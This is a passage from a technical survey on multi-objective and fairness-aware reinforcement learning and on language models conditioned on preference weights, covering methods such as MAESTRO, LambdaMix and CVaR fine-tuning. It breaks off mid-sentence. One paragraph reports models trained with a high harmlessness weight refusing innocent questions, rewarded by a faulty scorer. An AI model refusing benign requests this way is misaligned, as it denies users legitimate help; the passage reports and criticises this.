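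Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a policy that ignores past rewards does much worse than one that remembers them. First, one of n groups, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The policy then picks one group to leave out and gives 1 to all the others. If it remembers which group was rewarded first, it can leave that group out, and every group ends with 1. If it doesn't, it leaves out the right group with probability 1/n. Otherwise one group ends with nothing, which makes Nash welfare zero, so the expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

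Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard even when the policy can remember, which means that getting within some fixed factor of the optimum is NP-hard. They start from a problem known to be APX-hard, that of dividing m indivisible items among n people to maximise the geometric mean of their utilities. In their reduction, each state is an item, and the action chooses who gets it. The reward is the recipient's utility for the item, and the process then moves to the next item. Any good policy for this process gives a good allocation of the items, so finding the policy must be at least as hard. The process is deterministic and has only as many states as there are items.

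The result holds for ESR, which applies the welfare function to each run. For SER, which applies it to expected returns, Fan and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that efficiently finds the best randomised policy. A developer who is content with SER can therefore keep Envelope Q-learning and translate exponents into weights.

For ESR, Fan and colleagues propose Welfare Q-learning, a heuristic that keeps a table of return vectors. When it acts, it chooses the action that maximises W(accrued rewards + γ^c·Q(s, a)), where W is the welfare function and c is the number of steps taken so far. When it updates the table, it chooses the next action by the welfare of future returns alone. This keeps the table small, but the stored values describe a policy that ignores accrued rewards, so they treat these values only as a lower estimate of what is achievable.

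The proof that the table converges assumes that each update brings any two tables closer together, which fails near a tie. For example, estimates of (10, 1) and (1, 10) have the same geometric mean, so a tiny change in either determines which one the update passes back, and each number in the result can jump by 9. It is therefore better to check convergence in each application.

The welfare Q-learning heuristic did well in two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi served several routes and earned a separate reward for each. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare, followed by a policy that took turns optimizing for each route. The best fixed weights did worst, because no weighting led the taxi to serve every route. In the second, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When the experimenters rescaled the value of swords to 50, the agent with fixed weights switched to swords and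 neglected gems, while the Nash welfare agent gathered about the same mix as before. Learning was slower with more reward dimensions. Each Q-table is also learned for a single welfare function, so a deployer can't adjust the trade-off after training.

### A network that takes rank weights

Siddique and colleagues combine the adjustable network with a fair welfare function. The deployer chooses an ordered list of weights for the generalized Gini function, which applies the largest weight to the group with the lowest return. The deployer doesn't set an exponent, although a developer could translate exponents into these lists.

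Their theoretical argument starts from the claim, discussed earlier, that the convex coverage set always contains a best policy. They state it for all concave piecewise-linear welfare functions, but it holds only if the set includes randomised mixtures of policies. In the proof, they write the welfare function as the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the groups. By definition, the coverage set contains a best policy for each assignment. But different assignments can have different best policies, and the proof doesn't show that the set contains a policy that is best for the lowest of the sums.

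There are three versions of the method:

- **F-MDQ** replaces the weighted sum in the Q-learning update with the Gini function. It counts the reward just received and the estimated future, but nothing earlier. As published, it maximises over actions only, without Envelope Q-learning's search over other weightings.
- **FN-MDQ** adds accrued rewards to the state.
- **FNS-MDQ** also draws its actions from a probability distribution.

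The reasons for the last two additions are weaker than they look. Siddique and colleagues define their goal in terms of expected returns, and a standard result on Markov decision processes is that a randomised policy without memory can match the expected discounted returns of any policy with memory. Memory can still help a deterministic policy, or make up for a short-sighted update. The printed formula also gives the system no reason to randomise, because it scores each action separately and then averages the scores. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower return, a coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) would score 3.7, the same as either action alone, whereas scoring its expected returns of (5.5, 5.5) would give 5.5.

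The experiments covered three domains. In species conservation, the policy manages sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, and each species' population density is a return. In resource gathering, the policy collects gold and gems worth 1 each and stones worth 0.4 on a 5 × 5 grid. In web advertising, the policy chooses either a general advertisement or one for any of seven products, and earns a reward for a product if that product sells after being advertised.

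The new methods had the highest Gini welfare in all three domains. FN-MDQ beat F-MDQ in species conservation, and FNS-MDQ beat both. Some advantage was expected because the baselines had not trained on this welfare function. The table also compares hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of returns the policies cover together, and shows the number of distinct trade-offs found in brackets. GPI-LS chooses which weights to train on next, and PCN is a network that takes a target return as input.

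| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 (19.7) | 11.69 (6.0) | 10.17 (43.5) |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 (12.0) | 7.33 (43.0) | 10.44 (41.0) |
| Envelope | 2.35 (5.6) | 17.51 (19.8) | 10.55 (51.5) |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 (6.6) | 16.92 (31.3) | 10.45 (48.0) |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 (11.7) | 20.38 (33.5) | 10.51 (52.2) |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 (15.4) | 24.40 (36.1) | 10.62 (51.1) |

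F-MDQ has a slightly lower hypervolume than Envelope Q-learning in every domain, so fairness alone did not widen the range of options. FNS-MDQ has the highest hypervolume in all of them, but its lead in advertising is far smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 2. Hypervolume also does not measure whether a given weighting produces the policy it should.

In species conservation, the experimenters tested weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which the network had not trained on, and found the new methods more balanced than Envelope Q-learning. But their definition requires weights in strictly descending order, and only (0.9, 0.1) meets that requirement. If the program sorts the weights, (0.1, 0.9) is the same setting as (0.9, 0.1); otherwise, it gives priority to the better-off species.

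### Asking for returns instead of weights

A Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) instead takes as input the return the user wants for each group and the number of steps available, and it outputs a probability for each action. It learns by imitating stored runs, predicting which action was taken in a given state when the run went on to deliver a given return. To find better runs, the training procedure picks one of the best return vectors so far, raises it slightly, and uses the result as the network's next target.

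A request such as "satisfy 30% of this group's demand and 25% of that group's" is easy to understand, and anyone can compare it with what each group receives. But the user needs to know what is achievable, because the network has no examples to imitate for an impossible target.

The number of possible trade-offs can also become unmanageable. Michailidis and colleagues cite a two-objective problem in which N successive choices lead to 2^N different return vectors, all with the same total and on the Pareto front. Twenty choices produce over a million vectors. Lorenz dominance eliminates all but the two closest to equality, though in other problems the remaining set can still be very large.

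Lorenz Conditioned Networks use Lorenz dominance to decide which runs to keep for imitation. The basic version ranks each stored run by how close its returns are to the nearest vector that no other Lorenz-dominates, with a penalty for runs that resemble many others. This can still favour very unequal results. For example, neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) Lorenz-dominates the other, so both would serve as reference points. Two variants therefore compare every run with a single point. One uses the average of the non-dominated vectors, and the other uses the highest total found so far, divided equally. A further version uses λ to relax the filter. Because λ affects which runs the network learns from, the developer has to set it before training, and the deployer then chooses among the targets that remain.

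In the transport experiments, the policy draws a new line across a grid of city cells, moving to a neighbouring cell at each step. The grid has 841 cells in Xi'an and 1,645 in Amsterdam. Michailidis and colleagues divided the cells into 2 to 10 equal groups by average house price. Each group's return is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies. They compared their methods with PCN and GPI-LS, allowing each at most 30,000 training steps, and report that theirs did better overall, particularly with many groups.

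One of their measures was Sen welfare, the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality. Returns of (5, 3) score 7, while (8, 0) scores 4. A method that filters out unequal runs should do well on this measure, so it helps that they also used hypervolume and the average score over many weightings, which don't reward equality directly.

### Where to combine the objectives

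Many policies for continuous control learn with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic. The critic predicts returns, and an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, but clips the change so that no single update goes too far. A developer can apply the deployer's weights at several points in this process, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared four options on simulated humanoid robots:

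- Add up the weighted rewards at the start and train one critic on the sum.
- Train a critic for each objective and add up the weighted advantages before clipping.
- Clip each objective separately and add up the weighted results.
- Do the same, but first remove from each objective's gradient whatever conflicts with another's, a technique called PCGrad.

The weights covered five aspects of walking style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. A separate reward for following the commanded movement had a fixed weight. The experimenters raised one style weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95. In the table, "own response" is the average change in that style's return per unit of weight. "Leakage" is the average size of the change in each of the other styles' returns.

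| Simulator and method | Hypervolume | Own response | Leakage | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, clipped losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions, PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit, rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
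| MimicKit, clipped losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, combining rewards early gave a much wider range of behaviour and almost twice the task reward. In MimicKit, combining them early gave a narrower range, and the task rewards were nearly equal. Combining them later reduced leakage in both. Huang and colleagues conclude that no option is best everywhere, but they did not isolate the cause of the difference. Advantages are linear in rewards and in the critic's predictions, so the first two options would give identical updates if the critics were perfect. The gap in ProtoMotions must therefore come from learning errors or implementation details.

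Low leakage can also mean that a control hardly works. With combined advantages in ProtoMotions, a higher smoothness weight produced a smoother walk in only 53% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. With early combination, by contrast, changing the energy weight affected the other styles more, on average, than it affected energy use.

In welfare trade-offs, some leakage is correct. If two groups compete for the same budget, raising one group's weight should lower the other's return. A deployer needs to know whether that return falls by as much as it would under the best policy for those weights, and a count of leakage doesn't measure this.

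### Does one network fall short of specialists?

There is little direct evidence on how well conditioned policies perform compared with policies specialised for a single weighting. In *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity*, Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues (2024) cite work from 2020 as showing that conditioned policies have done worse at any given weighting. To guard against this, they use a conditioned network to guide the search but also store specialised policies.

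The fruit-tree task shows a related effect. Envelope Q-learning came close to the optimum when the task had 32 optimal solutions, but after the same 5,000 episodes, both coverage and accuracy were worse with 128. The cause could be that a single network has to divide its capacity among more behaviours, but a deeper tree also takes longer to explore, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Conflict between the objectives' gradients seems a less likely cause, at least for the humanoids, because PCGrad did no better than adding the clipped losses.

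Uneven sampling of weights is another likely reason, and even uniform sampling can make some weightings rare. With ten groups and weights drawn uniformly from all sets that add up to one, a particular group gets more than half the total weight in only one episode in 512. The network has therefore had little training on the weights a deployer would choose to give that group strong priority. Relearning from stored runs under other weights helps, but only if those runs include the actions that such a priority would call for.

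Sampling can also waste effort on settings that nobody will request. In the earlier ellipse example, exponents from 1 to minus infinity correspond to weights on group 1 between 0.20 and 0.50. Drawing that weight uniformly from 0 to 1 would put 70% of the samples outside that range. A developer who plans to offer only exponents can estimate the range from a short first round of training and then concentrate the samples there, with some margin in case the estimate is wrong.

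## Training a language model that takes the weights as input

Envelope Q-learning's recipe carries over to language models with little change: draw weights at random, show them to the model, and train it on the weighted sum they define. The developer looks for the model parameters that maximise

E_w[ E[w·r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) ].

Here w is a set of weights sampled from a distribution that the developer picks, π_w is the model when it receives those weights, y is its answer to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the vector of reward scores. The main difference is that envelope Q-learning can reuse an old record under new weights, while PPO and similar algorithms learn from answers that the current model has just written under the weights in question. With these algorithms, the model gets little direct training on weights that are rarely sampled.

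The builder has to decide where the weights enter the model, which weights to train on, and whether the input should be a list of weights at all.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

The earliest methods used supervised learning. SteerLM (2023) fine-tuned a model on answers labelled with attributes, and Rewards-in-Context (2024) on answers labelled with reward scores. In Rewards-in-Context, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer scores every answer in a dataset with every reward model, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the answer. Later rounds repeat this with high-scoring answers that the model has generated. The deployer then asks for particular scores, much as the user of a Pareto Conditioned Network asks for particular returns. A deployer who has only weights needs a function that uses each reward's range to turn them into target scores.

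MO-ODPO (2025) puts the weights in the prompt. In training, it draws a set of weights, samples two answers from the model, and marks the one with the higher weighted score as preferred. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The size of the gap between the two scores has no effect.

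The scale of the rewards therefore matters. Suppose helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10, harmlessness from 0 to 1, and both have a weight of 0.5. An answer that scores 6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness beats one that scores 5 and 0.9, by 3.05 to 2.95, although it is only slightly more helpful and far more harmful. If we first divide each score by its range, the second answer wins by 0.70 to 0.35. MO-ODPO rescales the rewards for this reason.

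The method also needs a starting model whose answers already vary in how they trade off the objectives. If the more helpful of two answers is always the more harmless one too, it scores higher under every weighting, and training doesn't teach the model to use the weights. When Lee and colleagues ran their own version on LLaMA-2-7B, training only LoRA adapters, the results hardly changed with the weights. They attribute this to their setup rather than the method, because the original work trained a larger model for longer, updated all its parameters, and produced a range of trade-offs.

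He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, return to reinforcement learning. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, puts one special token per objective in front of the prompt, each followed by its weight. It trains with PPO on the weighted rewards and adds a penalty whenever

((R_1 − w_1)² + … + (R_n − w_n)²) / n

exceeds a tolerance, where R_i is the average reward for objective i. A small calculation at each step sets the balance between the two parts, aiming for an update that improves both.

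The penalty treats each weight as a target for the corresponding reward, not just as a measure of its importance. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the model can earn rewards of (0.9, 0.9). The penalty is 0.25 for those rewards and zero for (0.8, 0.2), so it favours the outcome in which both rewards are lower. If the rewards stood for the welfare of two groups, group 1 would lose 0.1 and group 2 would lose 0.7. The weighted-sum part of the objective favours (0.9, 0.9), so the result depends on which part has the larger effect.

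In return, the weights can control the ratio of the rewards in cases where a weighted sum can't. In a small game where a fisherman can fish or gather wood, He and colleagues show that PPO on the weighted sum produces results dominated by one activity, as one would expect if the front is nearly straight. Multi-Objective Control stayed close to the requested proportions. A builder who uses Multi-Objective Control can still offer exponents, but has to build the lookup table from measured returns, because the formula that derives weights from an exponent assumes a weighted sum.

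Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, also puts the weights in the prompt. They appear first, as percentages, followed by a short description of each objective and an instruction to favour the objective with the higher weight when objectives conflict. PPO then trains the model on the weighted rewards, with a separate critic output for each objective. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range at the extremes.

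Because the objectives appear as text, a deployer can name ones the model wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to balance harmlessness against helpfulness and prompted it to balance humour against helpfulness instead. They also tested the opposite swap with a second model. Changing only the prefix produced most of a front, which was four to five times as wide as the one the starting model produced with the same prompts. The models had learned something general about following stated priorities. For welfare trade-offs, this means a deployer could name a group that no reward model represents, but the answers would then reflect the model's assumptions about what that group wants.

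### Building the weights into the parameters

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, let the weights change the model itself. The developer chooses a subset of the parameters and keeps one copy of it, θ_i, for each objective. The remaining parameters serve every setting. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw weights w, normally from a uniform distribution.
2. Set the chosen parameters to w_1·θ_1 + … + w_n·θ_n.
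3. Generate answers with the resulting model and score them by the weighted reward, less the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. Update the shared parameters and all the copies.

In step 4, the gradient for copy i is w_i times the gradient for the mixture. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), copy 1 gets a gradient four times as large as copy 2's, and both gradients come from the weighted reward. At (1, 0), the model consists of copy 1 alone and trains only on reward 1, as a specialist would. Conditional Language Policy trains the intermediate mixtures directly, whereas rewarded soups apply the same mixing formula only after the specialists have finished training.

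The full version of the method keeps a copy of every parameter for each objective. The attention-only version copies the attention layers, which the model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. These hold about a third of the parameters in each layer of a standard transformer, so with two objectives the model grows by roughly a third instead of doubling. The prompt-only version copies no parameters and puts the preference weights in the prompt as text.

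Wang and colleagues tested the approach on two summarisation datasets and report better trade-offs than with earlier methods. According to Lee and colleagues, Wang's group found that prompt-conditioned models were particularly sensitive to the distribution of training weights and were easier to steer when that distribution was narrower.

Panacea, another method from 2024, makes the conditioned part much smaller. It uses a kind of LoRA adapter that writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

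ΔW = σ_1·u_1·v_1ᵀ + σ_2·u_2·v_2ᵀ + …,

where u_j and v_j are vectors and the singular value σ_j sets how strongly pattern j applies. Panacea uses the deployer's weights as singular values in every adapted layer, so raising an objective's weight turns up one pattern per matrix. Training maximises the weighted return averaged over weights from a fixed distribution, uniform apart from extra emphasis on the single-objective extremes.

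Karouzos and Aletras give each objective a full adapter instead of a single pattern. In their method, LambdaMix, a layer's weights are

W(w) = W_0 + c·(w_1·B_1·A_1 + … + w_n·B_n·A_n),

where W_0 is the frozen original, each product B_i·A_i is one objective's LoRA adapter, and c is a constant. As in Conditional Language Policy, the same w mixes the adapters and weights the rewards. The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Training starts at equal weights and gradually widens the range, so that the adapters learn a reasonable compromise before they have to specialise.

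Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with the prompt-only version of Conditional Language Policy, retrained with GRPO. Both models answered the same test prompts at 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model:

| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest helpfulness score | 1.93 | 0.30 |
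| Highest minus lowest harmlessness score | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Settings that no other setting beats on both scores | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Score falls when its weight rises | 1 | 5 |
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |

The prompt-conditioned model had the second-highest hypervolume of the methods tested on Qwen3.5-9B, so its answers were good, but changing the preference weights had very little effect on them. LambdaMix's lead in responsiveness was narrower on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where its helpfulness range was 0.79, against 0.58 for Multi-Objective Control, the most responsive alternative. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had the highest hypervolume.

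The weights w have to set both the adapter mixture and the reward weights. If only the mixture varies, every mixture trains towards the same trade-off, and if only the reward weights vary, the model receives conflicting training signals with nothing to distinguish them. In an experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras found that varying both gave a wider range of scores and a higher hypervolume than varying either alone.

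The weights can also enter at the end of the model. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes them through a small network and adds the result to the model's final hidden state, just before the layer that scores each possible next word. Because that layer is linear, the addition raises or lowers each word's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the position or the prompt. Raising the harmlessness weight could make "sorry" more likely everywhere, but it couldn't make refusals more likely only for dangerous questions. The weights affect the rest of the model only indirectly, through the words it has already written.

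### Does the prompt or the parameters work better?

The evidence conflicts on whether conditioning works better through the parameters or the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras found that adapters responded far more strongly than a prompt, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also found parameter changes more reliable than written instructions. But Lee and colleagues' prompt-conditioned MAESTRO clearly beat Panacea, which works through the parameters. These studies differ in base model, training algorithm and sampling of weights, and nobody has yet compared MAESTRO and LambdaMix directly.

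A plausible reason for the adapters' advantage is that changing w changes the mixture's computation as soon as the adapters begin to differ during training. With a prompt, the model first has to learn that the "80%" and "20%" near the start of its input matter, and the reward is only a noisy signal of this. Lee and colleagues add that a longer prompt competes with the prefix for influence over the answer. Prompting can still work if training puts enough emphasis on the preference weights, so a builder who wants to keep the model's architecture unchanged should first check how much the scores change between the extreme weights.

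Both groups also compared their single model with specialists each trained for one weighting, and report that it matched or beat them. A specialist that has reached the optimum for its weighting can't score lower than a shared model on that weighted sum, at least if both can represent the same policies. Yet LambdaMix at equal weights scored higher on helpfulness than every specialist, including those trained on helpfulness alone, which were evidently far from optimal. The results suggest that joint training uses a limited budget well, but they don't establish how much performance a shared model gives up compared with well-trained specialists.

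### Which weights to train on

Most of these methods draw training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

w_1^(α_1−1) · w_2^(α_2−1) · … · w_n^(α_n−1).

The distribution is uniform when every α is 1. Larger values favour balanced weights, and values below 1 favour the extremes. With two objectives, the first weight exceeds 0.9 in 20% of draws if both α's are 0.5, in 10% if they are 1, and in 0.09% if they are 5. In one training pass over 30,000 prompts with both α's at 5, the first weight would exceed 0.9 about 27 times.

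No single value of α works everywhere. Lee and colleagues trained models with all three values on HH-RLHF, a dataset of requests to an assistant. For harmlessness against helpfulness, α = 5 gave the best front. For humour against helpfulness, it gave the worst front and the model barely changed its behaviour, while α = 0.5 restored the range of behaviour. In the work on MO-ODPO, the best value also varied, from 1.0 on one benchmark to 0.7 on another.

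Training on the average return over a fixed distribution can also make a model worse on rare weightings. Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are hard to do well on, and a change to the model raises the weighted return by 1 for the other 90% but lowers it by 1 for these. The average rises by 0.8, so training favors the change. If the hard weightings prioritize a small group, its members lose the most.

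MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. It sets up a contest in which the model tries to raise its weighted return and a sampler looks for a Dirichlet distribution under which that return is low. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts, generate answers and score them.
2. Replace each score with a smoothed version of its rank within the batch, between 0 and 1, so that no objective dominates because of its units. R is then the weighted sum of an answer's ranks.
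3. For each objective i, compute g_i, the batch average of (R − R̄)·(log w_i − E[log w_i]), where R̄ is the average R and the expectation is under the current distribution. If answers did worse when objective i had a high weight, g_i is negative.
4. Multiply α_i by exp(−η·g_i), where η is 0.1 for two objectives. A negative g_i therefore brings more training on high weights for objective i.
5. Draw weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and train the model on them with PPO.

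The sampler adjusts a whole distribution over weightings because the single worst weighting could change sharply between rounds, and training on that one alone would keep switching targets.

Lee and colleagues say that the sampler moves towards the weights at which the model performs worst, but "worst" here means the lowest weighted return, not the largest gap between the model's return and the best achievable one. For the ellipse in the earlier examples, even a perfect model has a weighted return of 10 at weights of (1, 0), 5.59 at (0.5, 0.5) and 4.47 at (0.2, 0.8). A sampler that used these raw returns would concentrate on (0.2, 0.8), although there is nothing left to improve there. MAESTRO's ranks remove the difference in levels, since each objective's ranks average one half in every batch, but they don't measure the gap either. To measure it, a builder would have to estimate the best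 achievable return at several weightings, for example by training a few specialists.

Meta-Aligner takes almost the opposite approach, using a second network to read each prompt and propose the weights to train on. Part of this network's training signal favours weights under which the model already assigns high probability to the selected answers, preferences that Xu and colleagues call "easy" for the model. The other part favours putting more weight on the rewards for which the answer scored highest. This may make training steadier, but it ties the weights to the prompt. If medical questions nearly always come with a high harmlessness weight, the model gets little practice at answering them with a lower one, which a deployer might well choose.

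A shared model may also need a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point. With n objectives and a symmetric distribution of weights, each reward has an average weight of 1/n. Any part of the model that ignores the weights therefore receives each reward at 1/n of its strength, while a specialist receives its own reward in full. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a model that ignores the weights completely, dividing the penalty coefficient β by n gives each reward the same strength relative to the penalty as it has for a specialist. This scaling improved their fronts, but they also raised the limit on total drift in the same runs, which may explain part of the gain.

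### MAESTRO's results

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails (a set of mostly harmful requests) and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives averages over five training runs for BeaverTails and the summaries. "Return" is the weighted return averaged over 11 weightings. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups that blends models trained on mixtures of the rewards.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Return | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Return | Summary–faithful: hypervolume | Return |
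|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 6.98 | 1.23 | 1.47 | 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 4.55 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO led on both measures by much more than the variation between runs, and it took the fewest GPU hours to train. Its lowest weighted return across the 11 settings was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 0.41 for the next best method. The two methods from 2024 did worse than rewarded soups, which trains on no intermediate weights, so conditioning a single model doesn't by itself ensure better results. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's front again lay outside those of most other methods.

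On the summaries, though, MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs, and Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average returns. Lee and colleagues trace this to the rewards. In dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness models put two answers in the same order only 26% of the time, so improving one score usually worsens the other. For the summaries, the two reward models agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and there was little trade-off between them. When Lee and colleagues replaced one of these reward models with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weighting, and even policies trained separately for each weighting hardly differed.

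Before training, the builder can therefore use a little compute to check how strongly the groups' rankings conflict, by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them with each group's reward model. If the rankings hardly conflict, letting deployers trade one group's welfare against the other's will make little difference.

Optimising against a reward model can also produce answers that only that model rates highly. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored each method's answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both dialogue datasets. Rewards-in-Context's scores collapsed, which suggests that it had fitted the quirks of the original reward models. Its design makes it prone to this, because its training prompts contain those models' scores and it learns which answers go with them.

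The new scorers also exposed a fault in one of the original ones. On HH-RLHF, models with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. Models trained with every method made the same mistake, so BeaverTails, where a refusal is usually right, gives the fairer comparison. Extreme settings are risky for builders because they optimise for a single reward model, which brings out its faults.

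The work is a preprint, and it uses only LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, with answers of at most 128 tokens. Lee and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and had to reimplement Panacea and MO-ODPO because neither offered code that they could run in their setting. In their set-up, the adversarial sampler matched or beat the three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. The size of its advantage over well-tuned versions of the other methods on a current model is less certain. Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on newer models but did not compare it with MAESTRO.

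### Choosing a utility function or a level of risk

The input usually sets the weights in a weighted sum of rewards, but it can be any label for which the developer can specify what the model should maximise. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of utility functions. Each is a small neural network that turns reward scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into a single number that rises whenever any score rises. The functions are trained to differ both in their values and in how steeply they respond to each reward. The deployer selects a function by its index, which appears as a token after the prompt. Cheng and colleagues prefer this to numerical targets because language models often handle fine numerical differences badly.

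The model learns what each token means from labelled answers. For every answer in the training data, the developer computes its utility under each function and converts the result to a percentile among all the answers. The answer then gets the token of the function that ranks it highest, and the model learns to reproduce it after that token. Suppose the library consists of two familiar functions, the mean and the minimum, and the data of four answers:

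| Scores | Mean | Rank by mean | Minimum | Rank by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.60 | **1st** | 0.3 | 2nd |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.55 | **2nd** | 0.2 | 3rd |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 3rd | 0.5 | **1st** |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.45 | 4th | 0.1 | 4th |

The first two answers get the token for the mean and the third gets the token for the minimum. The fourth is the worst by both functions but still gets a token, so this stage also teaches the model some poor answers. A later stage should correct some of that by having the model write new answers and training it only on the good ones.

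A user can choose a function by rating a few example answers, and the system finds the function whose values are closest to those ratings. Alternatively, the user can supply weights, which the system converts into a target score vector. It then picks the function that gives that vector the highest value. The published version of this second method is flawed because it compares raw values across functions. If one function gives every vector at least 0.8 and another never gives more than 0.7, the system will never pick the second, whatever weights the user supplies. Comparing percentiles, which the training stage already uses, would avoid this problem.

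Liu and colleagues condition the model on how cautious it should be. The model takes a risk level *a* between 0 and 1 and maximises the average reward of the worst fraction *a* of its answers to a prompt, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If four equally likely answers have rewards of 1, 3, 6 and 10, the CVaR is 5 at *a* = 1 and 2 at *a* = 0.5. A low value of *a* suits medical advice, where one terrible answer matters more than many excellent ones, and a higher value suits creative writing.

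Training needs to know which answers count as the worst. CVaR equals the maximum, over all thresholds t, of

t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / a,

where R is the reward less the usual penalty for drift. In the example, t = 3 at a = 0.5 gives 3 − 0.5/0.5 = 2, the right answer. A small network therefore learns to predict the best threshold for each prompt and risk level while the language model trains alongside it. A second small network turns the risk level into mixing proportions for several sets of extra parameters. Conditional Language Policy needs no such network, because its weights already are proportions. A risk level is a single number whose effect is far from linear, particularly near zero, so the mapping has to be learned.

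Liu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and repeated the experiments with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. They report that one conditioned model came close to policies trained separately for each risk level. They also prove that if the model is within ε of the best possible value at each trained risk level, and neighbouring trained levels are at most h apart, then it is within ε + 2Lh of the best possible value at every risk level in the range. L measures how quickly the values can change with the risk level, so the bound holds only if they change smoothly.

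### Conditioning on an inequality-aversion exponent

None of these methods gives a language model an inequality-aversion exponent as input. A builder who wants exponents can train the model on weights and use a lookup table to convert exponents to weights. But the components for a model that takes the exponent directly already exist, and both UC-MOA and risk-conditioned fine-tuning come close to it.

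CVaR becomes a measure of inequality aversion if we apply it to groups instead of answers. For four groups with returns of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average over the worst-off fraction a is 5 at a = 1, 3 at a = 0.5 and 2 at a = 0.25, so lowering a moves the result from the mean to the minimum. Liu and colleagues instead apply it to the spread of one reward over possible answers to a prompt, and a model can be very cautious in that sense while consistently favouring one group.

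The simplest direct version would use ESR, with the power mean of each answer's scores as the reward. The exponent p can go down to minus infinity, so the developer needs a bounded scale to sample from. One option is s = 1/(2 − p), which is 1 for the mean, 1/2 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. The developer could give the model the exponent in the prompt, or through a small network like the one that handles risk levels. UC-MOA would need even less change, because the developer could replace its learned functions with a set of power means, as in the four-answer example.

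SER is harder to train for because it applies the power mean to average returns, which can't be computed from a single answer. The model could still take p as its input and train on a weighted sum, with weights proportional to J_i(p)^(p−1), where J_i(p) is group i's current average return at that exponent. A small network could predict these averages, as Liu and colleagues' network predicts thresholds. The weights would change with the returns, so the updates would probably need damping, as they did in the search for implied weights.

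Some parts of the existing methods would cause problems here. LambdaMix standardises its rewards, which makes some of them negative and removes the differences in level between groups that an exponent is meant to act on. The developer should instead compute the power mean from the original scores and standardise only the result, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A sampler that looks for low raw returns would also fail, because the power mean of any unequal set of returns falls as p falls. The sampler would drift towards low values of p even if the model were perfect at every exponent.

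## Combining separately trained models at the requested weights

A developer can also avoid training on mixed weights altogether. Rewarded soups, the method that Rame and colleagues introduced, do this in three steps:

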